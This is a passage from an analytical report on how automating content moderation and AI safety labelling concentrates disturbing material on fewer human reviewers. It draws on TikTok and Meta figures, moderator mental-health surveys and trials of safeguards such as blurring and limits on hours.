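If the AI removes clear violations, nearly everyone keeps their job and sees far less disturbing material. If it instead clears harmless items, eight reviewers stop seeing any disturbing material, but the other two see five times as much as before. If it does both, total exposure falls by 80%, but each remaining reviewer's exposure still rises, from 10 to about 17.

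The dose rises whenever the AI handles a larger share of the harmless items than of the disturbing ones. In the last row, it handles 89% of the harmless items and 80% of the disturbing ones. An AI system can therefore remove most of the disturbing content and still make the remaining jobs worse.

This assumes that reviewers keep the same pace. If the 200 items left in the third row each took twice as long to judge, the company would need four reviewers, and each would see 25 disturbing items instead of 50.

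Better software can raise or lower reviewers' exposure to harmful content. According to Jacobs, TikTok's Ali Law told the British radio station LBC that newer models can distinguish a knife in a cooking video from one in a violent video. Software that recognises only the knife may have to send both videos to a person. Software that can distinguish them could publish the first and remove the second, but a cautious company might let it publish cooking videos long before letting it remove violent ones, which would leave reviewers with the violent videos.

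### TikTok's removals

TikTok mostly fits the second row of the table. It removed about 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 0.5% of uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That implies about 35 billion uploads. People could have watched only a tiny fraction of those, so software must already have been clearing nearly all the harmless videos. Recently, it has also been removing more of the violations without human help.

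The clearest evidence comes from the European Union, because staffing there stayed about the same for a time. TikTok (2024) reported in October that automation removed 80% of violating videos, up from 62% a year earlier, while more than 6,000 people still moderated content in EU languages. The share left to people fell from 38% to 20%. Unless total removals nearly doubled, the average moderator had fewer violating videos to remove.

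Worldwide, the number left to people has since fallen further. The figures below come from TikTok's quarterly reports, as reported by Techarena (2025), Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*, Business Cafe, and Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*. The last column is the difference between the previous two.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Removed by automation | Removed in other ways |
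|---|---:|---:|---:|
| April to June 2025 | 189 million | 163.9 million | About 25 million |
| July to September 2025 | 204.5 million | 186.6 million | 17.9 million |
| October to December 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million | 22.7 million |
| April to June 2026 | 188 million | More than 97% | Under 6 million |

Removals that needed a person fell by more than three quarters in a year, though not steadily. TikTok (2026) warned in a letter to British MPs that new tools or events such as elections and conflicts can change removal figures. But total removals were almost the same at the start and end of that year, so a change in volume can't explain the fall.

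The average TikTok moderator probably removed fewer violating videos than before. The average would have risen only if TikTok had cut more than three quarters of its moderators. In a filing about late 2023, TikTok reported having more than 40,000 trust and safety staff worldwide, though not all of them review videos. The cuts reported in London number in the hundreds.

The count of removals leaves out appeals and videos that people watched and allowed to stay up. TikTok reinstated 8.4 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, more than a third of the number it removed without automation. Moderators decide appeals, so people presumably watched most of the reinstated videos, along with those whose creators appealed and lost. Many of the reinstated videos would have been harmless.

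TikTok's staff probably review more than the 240,000 videos a day that one report implies. Gatchalian (2025), in *How TikTok balances AI, human moderation to protect users*, reported that TikTok flags 1.6 million videos a day and that software removes 85% of them before staff see them, which would leave 240,000 for people. But TikTok removed 153 million videos in the last quarter of 2024, or about 1.66 million a day, so the 1.6 million is probably the number of removals. The 240,000 would then count only the videos removed after staff saw them, and staff also watch videos that break no rule.

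TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the EU without human review in the second half of 2025, according to the trade news site Global Dating Insights. This newest European figure can't be used to extend the earlier trend either, because it includes comments for the first time, and a rude comment may be much easier for software to classify than a video.

Automated detection has improved greatly in some of the more distressing categories. Social Media Today, a trade publication, reports that TikTok's software detected 90% of mental and behavioural health violations, up from 49% in 2023, and 77% of youth safety violations, up from 38%, although TikTok had fewer moderators. If software also removed everything it detected, the share left to people would have fallen by about 80% in the first category and 63% in the second. But software can detect a video about self-harm and still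 send it to a person for a decision.

TikTok also claims that its staff see 60% less graphic content, which comes closer to measuring exposure than removals do. If the figure is a total for all staff, though, the average moderator saw less only if the company kept more than 40% of its moderators. AFP's *TikTok's UK content moderation jobs at risk in AI shift* (2025) gives a vaguer version, that AI helps reduce the distressing content moderators see.

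### What moderators say about their queues

The moderators Gebrekidan interviewed said their job got worse. They first had to review 1,000 videos a day, of which about 3%, or 30, were graphic. TikTok later changed the target to 172 videos an hour, which is about 1,200 in seven hours of viewing. If 3% of those were graphic, a moderator would see about 36 graphic videos a day. A faster pace can therefore expose moderators to more graphic videos even if the percentage stays the same.

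Moderators in lower-income countries, including contractors in Nairobi, used to watch the most extreme videos in a first round, and London staff received what was left. After TikTok ended this two-round system, the London moderators began to see more graphic material, with no extra pay or support.

The testimony that queues in London got worse is believable, but the cause was a change in how TikTok divided the work. Ending the first round may have moved exposure from Nairobi to London without increasing the total. One moderator blamed AI for letting graphic videos through to users' feeds. That is a serious failure, but moderators don't get those videos in their queues unless someone reports them later. The interviews took place before August 2025, so they can't show whether the fall in human removals over the following year brought any relief.

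When only 3% of the videos in a queue are graphic, exposure can still become much more concentrated. Suppose a queue of 1,000 videos has 30 graphic ones, and new software removes half of the graphic videos and clears 90% of the others. That leaves 15 graphic videos and 97 others, so the graphic share rises from 3% to 13%. A moderator who still had to watch 1,000 videos a day would see about 134 graphic ones, more than four times as many as before.

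Averages also hide large differences between colleagues. Tribune's *Against the Clock App* (2026), an article based on interviews with TikTok moderators in several countries, describes two people in Johannesburg who work on the same regional queue and have the same targets. One replays footage of teenagers harming themselves in a school bathroom while the other, a few metres away, watches cooking and dance videos. Moderators with milder queues also told the magazine that they overhear disturbing videos or glimpse them on nearby screens. A count of reviewed items would not include this exposure.

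Moderators of live video reported the heaviest exposure. Software can remove an uploaded clip before anyone watches it, but a livestream may be harmless until a car crashes or someone attacks another person on camera. Live moderators have to keep watching to classify what happens. Automation may protect them much less than TikTok's figures for uploaded videos suggest. The company says automation frees its safety teams to deal with appeals and "fast-moving events", according to the South African site Social TV. Appeals may be mostly mild, but the events could include wars and terrorist attacks.

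Lynda Ouazar, who worked at TikTok for three years, told Elton that moderators still see pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape and self-harm. So their work isn't limited to subtle questions of context. But we can't tell from her list whether there is more or less of this material than there used to be.

Some of the work has moved to other people rather than being automated. One moderator told Gebrekidan that TikTok closed his in-house language team and gave its work to contractors, many of them in Portugal. He moved to live moderation, which the company later outsourced as well. When TikTok put several hundred British jobs at risk in August 2025, it said that other European offices and outside providers would take over the work, according to AFP.

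TikTok later told British MPs that using AI, third parties and specialist teams would make moderation faster and more effective. According to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025), the MPs complained that TikTok did not share the data or risk assessment behind this claim. They were concerned about harm to users, and a company could prove that users would be just as safe without showing anything about what its contractors have to watch.

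### Meta's plan to automate 90% of some reviews

Meta is automating both kinds of decision in the queue example. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, a 2025 report on the website of the US public radio station WBHM, quotes Meta as saying that language models were beginning to do better than people in some policy areas. Meta was also using the models to remove posts from the review queue when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rules. This shortens the queue but leaves the disturbing posts in it.

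In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced models to moderate content. The plan's aims include fewer scams, fewer accounts impersonating celebrities and more violations caught, according to *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Scams and fake celebrity accounts are rarely upsetting to look at, so handing them to models raises the share of upsetting material in what human reviewers still see. Meta also plans to automate repetitive reviews of graphic content, which should lower that share. The net effect depends on how many cases of each kind the models take.

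Reports disagree about whether the planned 90% refers to Meta's content review staff or to their work. eMarketer described it as a share of employees. The headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) also refers to staff, but the article says that AI already handled 50% of review tasks in June 2026 and would handle 90% by the end of the year. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) also applies the figure to workload, and only for specific content formats. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* describes it as a share of human review requests. All four draw on the same Financial Times report, and the figure is more likely a share of the work.

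Raising the models' share of the work from 50% to 90% would cut what is left for people from 50 tasks in every 100 to 10. Suppose five of those 50 tasks are disturbing. If the models take over 40 harmless tasks, all five disturbing ones are among the remaining ten, and their share rises from 10% to 50%. If the models take over four disturbing tasks and 36 harmless ones, one of the remaining ten is disturbing, and the share stays at 10%. The change could therefore leave each reviewer with the same number of disturbing tasks or five times as many, even if Meta cut staff exactly in line with the work.

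Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that "skeleton teams" were trying to moderate the company's platforms, Dupré reports. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that Meta had disbanded them. The Decoder adds that most of the people affected by Meta's layoffs have been outside contractors.

That doesn't necessarily mean each remaining reviewer sees more harmful content, because the employees also say that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected. Some appeals may never reach a reviewer. The accounts are good evidence of lost jobs and worse service, but they don't reliably show what the remaining reviewers see.

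Meta responded to the criticism by claiming that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. These figures don't measure exposure either, because a reviewer sees an extra violation only if the system passes it on instead of removing it automatically.

A more accurate machine can make an appeals queue more unpleasant to review. About one in ten of Meta's removals was wrong in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. Suppose Meta removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and that everyone whose post was wrongly removed appeals, along with a tenth of the others. Reviewers then read 100 harmless posts and 90 that broke the rules. If the machine makes half as many mistakes, they read 50 harmless posts and 95 that broke the rules. The queue is shorter, but the share of posts that broke the rules rises from 47%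 to 66%.

### Why social media is an imperfect guide to AI training

Social media is the largest case of AI replacing human review, but it differs from training a chatbot in ways that affect exposure. A platform has to decide whether to take down each post that someone reports, and a wrong decision affects a user, who can appeal. AI feedback in training doesn't need to escalate uncertain cases to people. A feedback model can record uncertainty as a label of 0.6 to 0.4, and one bad label among 182,831 will barely change the chatbot.

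Developers can also choose to generate fewer harmful answers, or skip a prompt that nobody wants to read about, whereas a platform has to deal with whatever its users upload. Most of the harmful material in chatbot training has also been text, without the sound and movement that moderators of live video describe. TikTok's 97% is therefore a poor forecast of how much safety training developers can automate. In 2022, the feedback model in Constitutional AI was already producing all of the harmlessness labels used for training.

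Reviewing flagged chats looks more like moderation, since a wrong decision could hurt a real user. But while TikTok's software took over removals that people used to make, a chatbot company's software creates much of the review queue. Conversations are usually private, so no audience can report them and no view count can trigger a second check. Reviewers therefore see mainly what a classifier sends them, and they may see more threats as the classifier gets better at spotting them.

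A developer could reduce reviews by letting a model ban accounts on its own and asking people only whether to call the police. Under the rule in the queue example, their queue would be short and consist almost entirely of threats to someone's life.

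## Whether the people who remain are better or worse off

Concentrating exposure on fewer people can increase total harm even when total exposure falls, if the harm to each person grows fast enough with their exposure.

Suppose 100 people each spend 10 hours a week on disturbing material, or 1,000 hours in all. AI cuts the total to 400 hours, and the company keeps ten people, who do 40 hours each. If the harm to each person is proportional to their weekly hours raised to some power a, the new total harm as a fraction of the old is (10 × 40^a) ÷ (100 × 10^a), or 4^a ÷ 10.

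| a | Damage from each extra hour | Harm to each person who stays | Total harm |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Less than the hour before | Doubles | Falls 80% |
| 1 | Same as the hour before | Rises fourfold | Falls 60% |
| 1.66 | More than the hour before | Rises tenfold | About the same |
| 2 | More than the hour before | Rises 16-fold | Rises 60% |

The ten people who stay are worse off in every row. The value of *a* determines only whether their extra harm is greater than the harm avoided by the 90 who left.

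The break-even value of a is log(old staff ÷ new staff) ÷ log(new dose ÷ old dose), so it depends on how deeply the company cuts staff. In the earlier queue example, software that removed clear violations and also cleared harmless posts reduced the number of reviewers needed from ten to about 1.2 and raised the dose from 10 to about 17 disturbing items a day. Total harm would fall in that case unless a was above 4. If the software only cleared harmless posts, total exposure stayed the same, so total harm would rise for any a above 1.

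### Whether harm has a tipping point

Harm may not follow a smooth curve. Grosskopf, Danan and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal model of PTSD susceptibility and timescales*, describe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include flashbacks and constant alertness to danger, as a state that a person can tip into. In their model, symptoms feed on themselves but also fade:

rate of change of symptoms = x²(1 − x) − Rx

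Here x is the level of symptoms, from 0 to a maximum of 1, and R is the person's resilience. If R is above 1/4, symptoms always fade once the stress is over. If R is lower, there is a tipping point. For someone with an R of 0.2, symptoms below about 0.28 fade, while those above it climb to about 0.72 and stay there. In one simulation, a single two-week period of stress did no lasting damage to such a person, but three such periods, four months apart, led to chronic PTSD.

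Grosskopf and colleagues chose a spread of resilience that makes roughly one person in ten susceptible. In the staffing example, that is about ten of the original 100 people and about one of those left after the cuts. If 10 hours a week is enough to tip all ten into illness, concentrating the work cuts the number of cases from ten to one. If 10 hours is safe and 40 is not, the number rises from zero to one. The same cut in staff can therefore help or hurt, depending on where the tipping point lies. The model can't be used to locate that point for content work because it has no data on content workers.

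There is also some reason to doubt that most people can cope with unlimited exposure. Wilker, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) write in *How to quantify exposure to traumatic stress?* that almost everyone in conflict regions develops PTSD once exposure becomes extreme, but that research concerns people who lived through war. For people who only read about crimes, *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* proposes that each case leaves a memory, so a heavy caseload means more memories and more things that can trigger them. This would explain why harm builds up, but it doesn't establish whether the hundredth case does more damage than the tenth.

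### What surveys of moderators found

The best-known evidence on how the amount of exposure relates to distress comes from Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. They asked moderators how often they saw distressing content at work and used ten questions to measure their psychological distress over the past week. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored significantly higher than those who saw it less than once a month.

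Of the 188 moderators who answered the distress questions, 34.6% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and 93.1% scored outside the healthy range, a group that includes people with low or mild distress. Pendse and colleagues cite the survey but give 93.1% as the moderate-to-severe share.

The link between exposure and distress stopped being statistically significant once Spence and colleagues adjusted for whether moderators talked to colleagues about upsetting content, got feedback on how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. They concluded that good working conditions help protect moderators. But heavy exposure might make people withdraw from colleagues or feel guilty about breaks. If so, adjusting for these factors hides some of the damage from exposure. Spence and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that trouble disengaging from the work may be a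 symptom of distress and not a cause.

They recruited through social media and professional networks, so moderators who were suffering may have been more likely to respond. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, largely avoided this problem by surveying a single company, where 160 of about 200 moderators took part. Moderators who saw distressing content every day again reported more distress, scoring 4.68 points higher on a 0-to-40 scale than those who saw it less than monthly. Those who saw it weekly or monthly scored only about 0.2 points higher than the less-than-monthly group.

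These numbers allow a very rough estimate of a, which Spence and DeMarco did not attempt. If "daily" means 20 working days a month, the daily group had about six times as many days of exposure as the weekly and monthly group, and about 25 times as much extra distress. That gives an a of about 1.8, slightly above the break-even point in the staffing example. But the estimate is very unreliable. If the weekly and monthly group had really scored 1.5 points higher, which is well within the survey's margin of error, a would be about 0.6 and total harm would fall by three quarters. Days are also a poor measure of exposure, because someone who sees one upsetting video a day and someone who watches them for eight hours a day both count as "daily".

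Individual differences were large. Only 16 of the 46 moderators with daily exposure (about a third) scored in the healthy or low range for distress, compared with two thirds of everyone else. Spence and DeMarco suggest that some people are naturally more resilient to the work. A company that kept only those people could increase their exposure with less harm than we would expect from the averages, but it would need to know in advance who they are.

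### Studies that found no effect of hours

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, measured exposure in hours, which fits the staffing example more closely. They surveyed 166 moderators who worked for international contractors, mainly in Asia and Latin America. They also studied 19 moderators in the Seattle area, along with 26 data labellers and technology support workers who did not expect to see distressing content. In the international survey, moderators who spent more hours a day on distressing material did not have significantly worse PTSD or depression symptoms. The same was true in the US sample.

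This doesn't show that dose is harmless. Most moderators spent about four hours a day or less on distressing content, perhaps because employers limited it, and Gauthier and colleagues warn that a stronger link could emerge at higher doses. In the staffing example, the dose rises from two hours a day to eight. The study has reasonably good data on the lower part of that range but little on the upper part, where the damage from concentration would occur.

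The study's results also depend on how the moderators were assessed. On a questionnaire, five of the 19 US moderators scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD. When trained interviewers assessed the same people, only one met the criteria for a current diagnosis. The interviewers found current mood disorders in three moderators and in no one in the comparison group. Gauthier and colleagues' statement that moderators were eight times as likely to have a mood disorder is based on those three people.

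Police who investigate child abuse images are another useful comparison, because some see disturbing material nearly every working day. Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues surveyed 500 investigators, forensic examiners and others in the United States for *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material* (2023). Neither the number of days a month they viewed the material nor their years in the job was noticeably related to their mental health. Those who watched many videos had slightly more depression and anxiety, and those who often saw violence beyond the sexual assault itself had slightly more symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

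The result for violence is small, but it matters for automation. If software takes the milder cases and leaves reviewers the most violent ones, their work could become more harmful even if their hours stay the same, and a limit on hours would not prevent that.

Investigators also differ from content workers in ways that could protect them. They may see an offender convicted, and investigators who more often learned how a case ended had better mental health, as did those with more control over the work assigned to them. Control was linked to mental health about twice as strongly as violent content was, though it accounted for only about 4% of the differences in mental health between people.

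### Hours and sleep in the AURA study

Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 content workers in 2023, including people who test AI models. Workers who spent more hours a week on content tended to sleep worse (r = 0.357, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The link was somewhat stronger for hours worked without a break (r = 0.430).

With a sample this small, the true correlation with weekly hours could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.55. The two correlations are also too close together to show that unbroken hours matter more than total hours. Both measures count time spent reviewing or generating content, some of which was probably harmless, and long hours of any work can disturb sleep. Average sleep quality was between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare.

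About 61% of the workers spent 30 to 40 hours a week on content. The nine red teamers spent much less, with a median of 15 hours a week and 1.5 hours at a stretch. This suggests that a labeller who moved to red teaming in 2023 might have had less exposure overall, even if an hour of inventing harmful content is worse than an hour of reading it. But nine people are too few to represent the occupation, and five of them also did labelling, with some doing moderation as well. Red teamers could also be working many more hours now.

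A correlation between hours and sleep measured at a single point in time can't give the value of *a* or show which came first. All these surveys also missed people who had already quit. If the most distressed workers leave, those who remain will make high-dose jobs look safer than they are. A better study would measure people before they start, record the hours and type of content they see, and keep following those who leave. Research is still far from that. According to *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025), only a few very recent studies have tried to measure or improve reviewers' well-being, and they don't agree on what to measure.

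### Whether the remaining jobs are better protected

More exposure per person would be easier to defend if the remaining workers had secure, well-paid jobs with good care. AI developers might replace large numbers of outside labellers with a few specialists on their own staff, but so far they have not clearly done so. Anthropic still relies on tens of thousands of people outside the company, some of them for red teaming, and Meta and TikTok seem to be moving moderation work in opposite directions.

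Pay varies widely between these jobs. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, 79% of the international moderators earned the equivalent of $30,000 a year or less, while 58% of the US moderators earned at least $90,000. Yet about 26% of each group had probable PTSD, and probable depression was only slightly less common in the United States, at 42% compared with 49%.

The US moderators also spent longer on distressing content, 4.7 hours a day compared with 3.0, so higher pay might have offset some of the extra exposure. There were only 19 of them, too few to tell whether it did. Fewer than half of the US moderators worked directly for a large technology company, so the comparison also doesn't cleanly separate in-house staff from contractors.

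Pay also affects whether workers can refuse content. Some moderators told UNI Global Union that they lost work when they opted out, so they had little real choice. In-house red teamers have steady pay but may also be unable to turn down a request. Volunteers at a public event can leave, and a few hours of testing a year exposes them to far less harmful content than a job would.

How employers measure productivity can make this worse. Many workers in AURA felt pressure to work long hours because their employers counted time worked or items reviewed. They were more open to measures that also accounted for the severity of the content. Such measures matter more after automation, when an unchanged quota can mean more graphic content in the same number of hours.

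### Counselling and secrecy

All 67 workers in AURA had access to professional support such as therapy. Nearly 80% of them were full-time employees, and Zhang and colleagues recruited through technology companies and their vendors, so the result is weak evidence about crowdworkers. Pendse and colleagues point out that many moderators and red teamers aren't formal employees of the companies they support and may lack benefits that would make mental healthcare affordable.

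Workers with access to support don't always use it or find it helpful. About 72% of the workers in AURA used it, but only five of the nine red teamers did. One interviewee called the sessions a waste because the rules didn't allow workers to discuss problems from outside work. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, 31% of moderators were at least somewhat concerned about whether the wellbeing service was confidential, and these moderators reported considerably more distress. Employees may reasonably worry about telling an employer's counsellor that the work has become too much.

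Workers may also have trouble getting support from friends and family. Many moderators have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and companies encourage or require red teamers to keep the weaknesses they find confidential. Gauthier and colleagues found that international moderators who had told fewer people about their job had worse PTSD and depression symptoms. This may be because people who feel unwell talk less, and the US sample didn't show the same pattern. Still, a developer could keep the details of an attack secret and let a red teamer tell a partner or therapist what the work is like.

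Smaller teams may make isolation worse. If a company cuts its reviewers from ten to one, the remaining reviewer has no colleagues who do the same job. The surveys suggest that such colleagues matter, but none covered what happens when a team shrinks.

### Legal claims over psychological harm

Moderators have had some success holding companies responsible. *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta paid $52 million to settle with moderators who developed PTSD on the job. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court that ruled a moderator's mental health condition was due to work. The ruling is better evidence of a legal link between the job and an illness, because a company can settle without a court deciding who was at fault.

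Under the standard American diagnostic manual, people can be diagnosed with PTSD from material they see on a screen only if the exposure is part of their work. Paid moderators can therefore qualify. It is less clear whether the diagnosis would cover a volunteer who tests a chatbot at a conference, or an ordinary user who reports a disturbing answer.

A legal claim modelled on the moderators' cases might fit red teamers' work badly, even if their distress is just as real. The manual refers to repeated or extreme exposure to the details of traumatic events, but an AI-written account of torture may describe something that never happened. Red teamers also report guilt or shame about what they got a model to write, which need not involve PTSD.

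### What safeguards would have to achieve

In the staffing example, the ten people who stay each receive four times their previous dose. To leave them as well off as before, a safeguard would have to remove 75% of the harm from each hour if a is 1, and about 94% if a is 2. Preventing a rise in total harm would take a smaller reduction, 37.5% if a is 2.

Limiting hours avoids the need for such powerful protection. Suppose the company keeps each person at 10 hours a week and spreads the remaining 400 hours over 40 people. If the content is no more disturbing than before, total harm falls by 60% whatever the value of a, and nobody is worse off. The company has to train 40 people instead of ten and find other work to fill the rest of their time, but it doesn't need to know the shape of the curve.

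Gauthier and colleagues recommend limits on daily exposure, and Spence and DeMarco recommend rotating people between types of content and requiring breaks. Neither study tested these measures. A large company could easily do so, for example by randomly assigning teams to a two-hour or four-hour daily limit and comparing their sleep and symptoms over a year.

In the survey by Mitchell and colleagues, investigators who took breaks from the material or talked to other officers on the case had better mental health. The result for talking to other officers agrees with what Spence and colleagues found about coworkers. Talking to people who do the same job has the most consistent support of any safeguard, but nobody in these studies assigned some workers to a peer group and others to none, so the association may arise because people who are coping well find it easier to talk.

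### Blurring, greyscale and imagined glass

In one study, blurring images lowered viewers' immediate distress ratings. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) later examined how people felt after a whole session, in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*. They randomly assigned 309 online participants to judge 32 images, most of them disturbing, in their original form, in greyscale or with a blur. The participants then read unrelated articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever an image came back to mind.

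Neither change made a difference. Mood worsened and anxiety rose by about the same amount in all three groups, and the data were about 20 times more likely if the changes had no effect on bad mood than if they had one. People who saw blurred images had about 40% more unwanted memories than those who saw the originals. That difference could easily be chance, but a safeguard should reduce such memories. Participants said they tried hard to imagine the blurred details, which might explain why the blur didn't help.

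In a second experiment, 365 people chose the image format themselves, as moderators at Meta can, and about 70% chose the originals. Again, those who chose greyscale or blurring felt no better afterwards, though people who expected to be upset may have been more likely to choose those formats.

Most participants had never worked as moderators, and the procedure took about 35 minutes, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of months of exposure. Lewitzka and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which real moderators spent two weeks working with unmodified images and two with modified ones. Greyscale increased positive feelings among 76 moderators, while blurring reduced them among 37, who found it frustrating to work with. Neither reduced negative feelings, though the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. In another trial, mock moderators who could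 adjust the blur with a slider felt more positive afterwards than those who saw unblurred images. A fixed blur had no such benefit, so control may have helped more than the blur itself.

Some advice has even less evidence to support it. Guides for journalists and others who handle traumatic images suggest imagining bulletproof glass in front of the screen. McDonough and colleagues randomly assigned 202 people to do the same kind of moderation task with or without this instruction, which they repeated between sets of images. They found no evidence that it reduced anxiety, bad mood or unwanted memories, and they recommend against advising moderators to use it. They also describe a study in which experienced moderators looked at pleasant pictures, such as baby animals, during breaks and ended up more stressed.

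### Resilience training

Employers often offer training in how to cope. The largest recent study, *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025), followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, mainly in Southeast Asia and India. The company offered them regular paid sessions during their shifts on skills such as calming the nervous system. Attendance was 80% to 90%.

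The table shows the average scores of the 131 moderators who completed all three surveys. Secondary traumatic stress means PTSD-like symptoms from exposure to other people's trauma, and compassion satisfaction is the pleasure people take in helping others.

| Measure | First 3 months in the job | After 11 to 16 months |
|---|---:|---:|
| Secondary traumatic stress (10 to 50) | 20.2 | 21.2 |
| Burnout (10 to 50) | 16.9 | 18.0 |
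| Compassion satisfaction (10 to 50) | 45.2 | 43.6 |
| Resilience (0 to 40) | 35.7 | 34.9 |

Savio and colleagues emphasise that secondary traumatic stress did not rise significantly. They also write that burnout declined, but the burnout scores went up, and higher scores mean more burnout. All the changes were small, and the average moderator stayed in the low range on both measures.

That is mildly encouraging about the job at TaskUs, but it can't show that the training worked, because every moderator in the study was offered it. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological traits that may put them at risk, so its moderators might have done well without the training. The researchers all worked for TaskUs.

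The people who stayed in the study may also have been healthier to begin with. The 131 in the table started with an average secondary stress score of 20.2, while the other 180 started at about 21.8. Some of those 180 had probably not worked there long enough for a third survey, but others may have left because of the work.

The wellbeing service in Spence and DeMarco's study had mixed results too. Moderators who used it had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but not significantly less general distress. Most said it made them feel heard or valued. Half of those who had moved into moderation from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. Spence and DeMarco tentatively attribute this to the service designed for moderators, but it might equally be because these moderators had left customer support, which can be unpleasant work.

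### Protecting people who write attacks

Nearly all of these safeguards are for people who look at harmful content. Showing images in greyscale can't help a red teamer who has to imagine how a trafficker would phrase a request. Counsellors used to working with moderators also may not expect a red teamer to feel guilty about being good at the job.

One red teamer interviewed for AURA found it helpful to work from a prepared list of prompts, because it was reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this". Models can now write many such lists. If the harm comes mainly from inventing attacks, giving red teamers model-written prompts could protect them even when they still have to read the answers. But it would also remove much of the reason to employ them, since developers mostly need people to come up with attacks that models don't generate.
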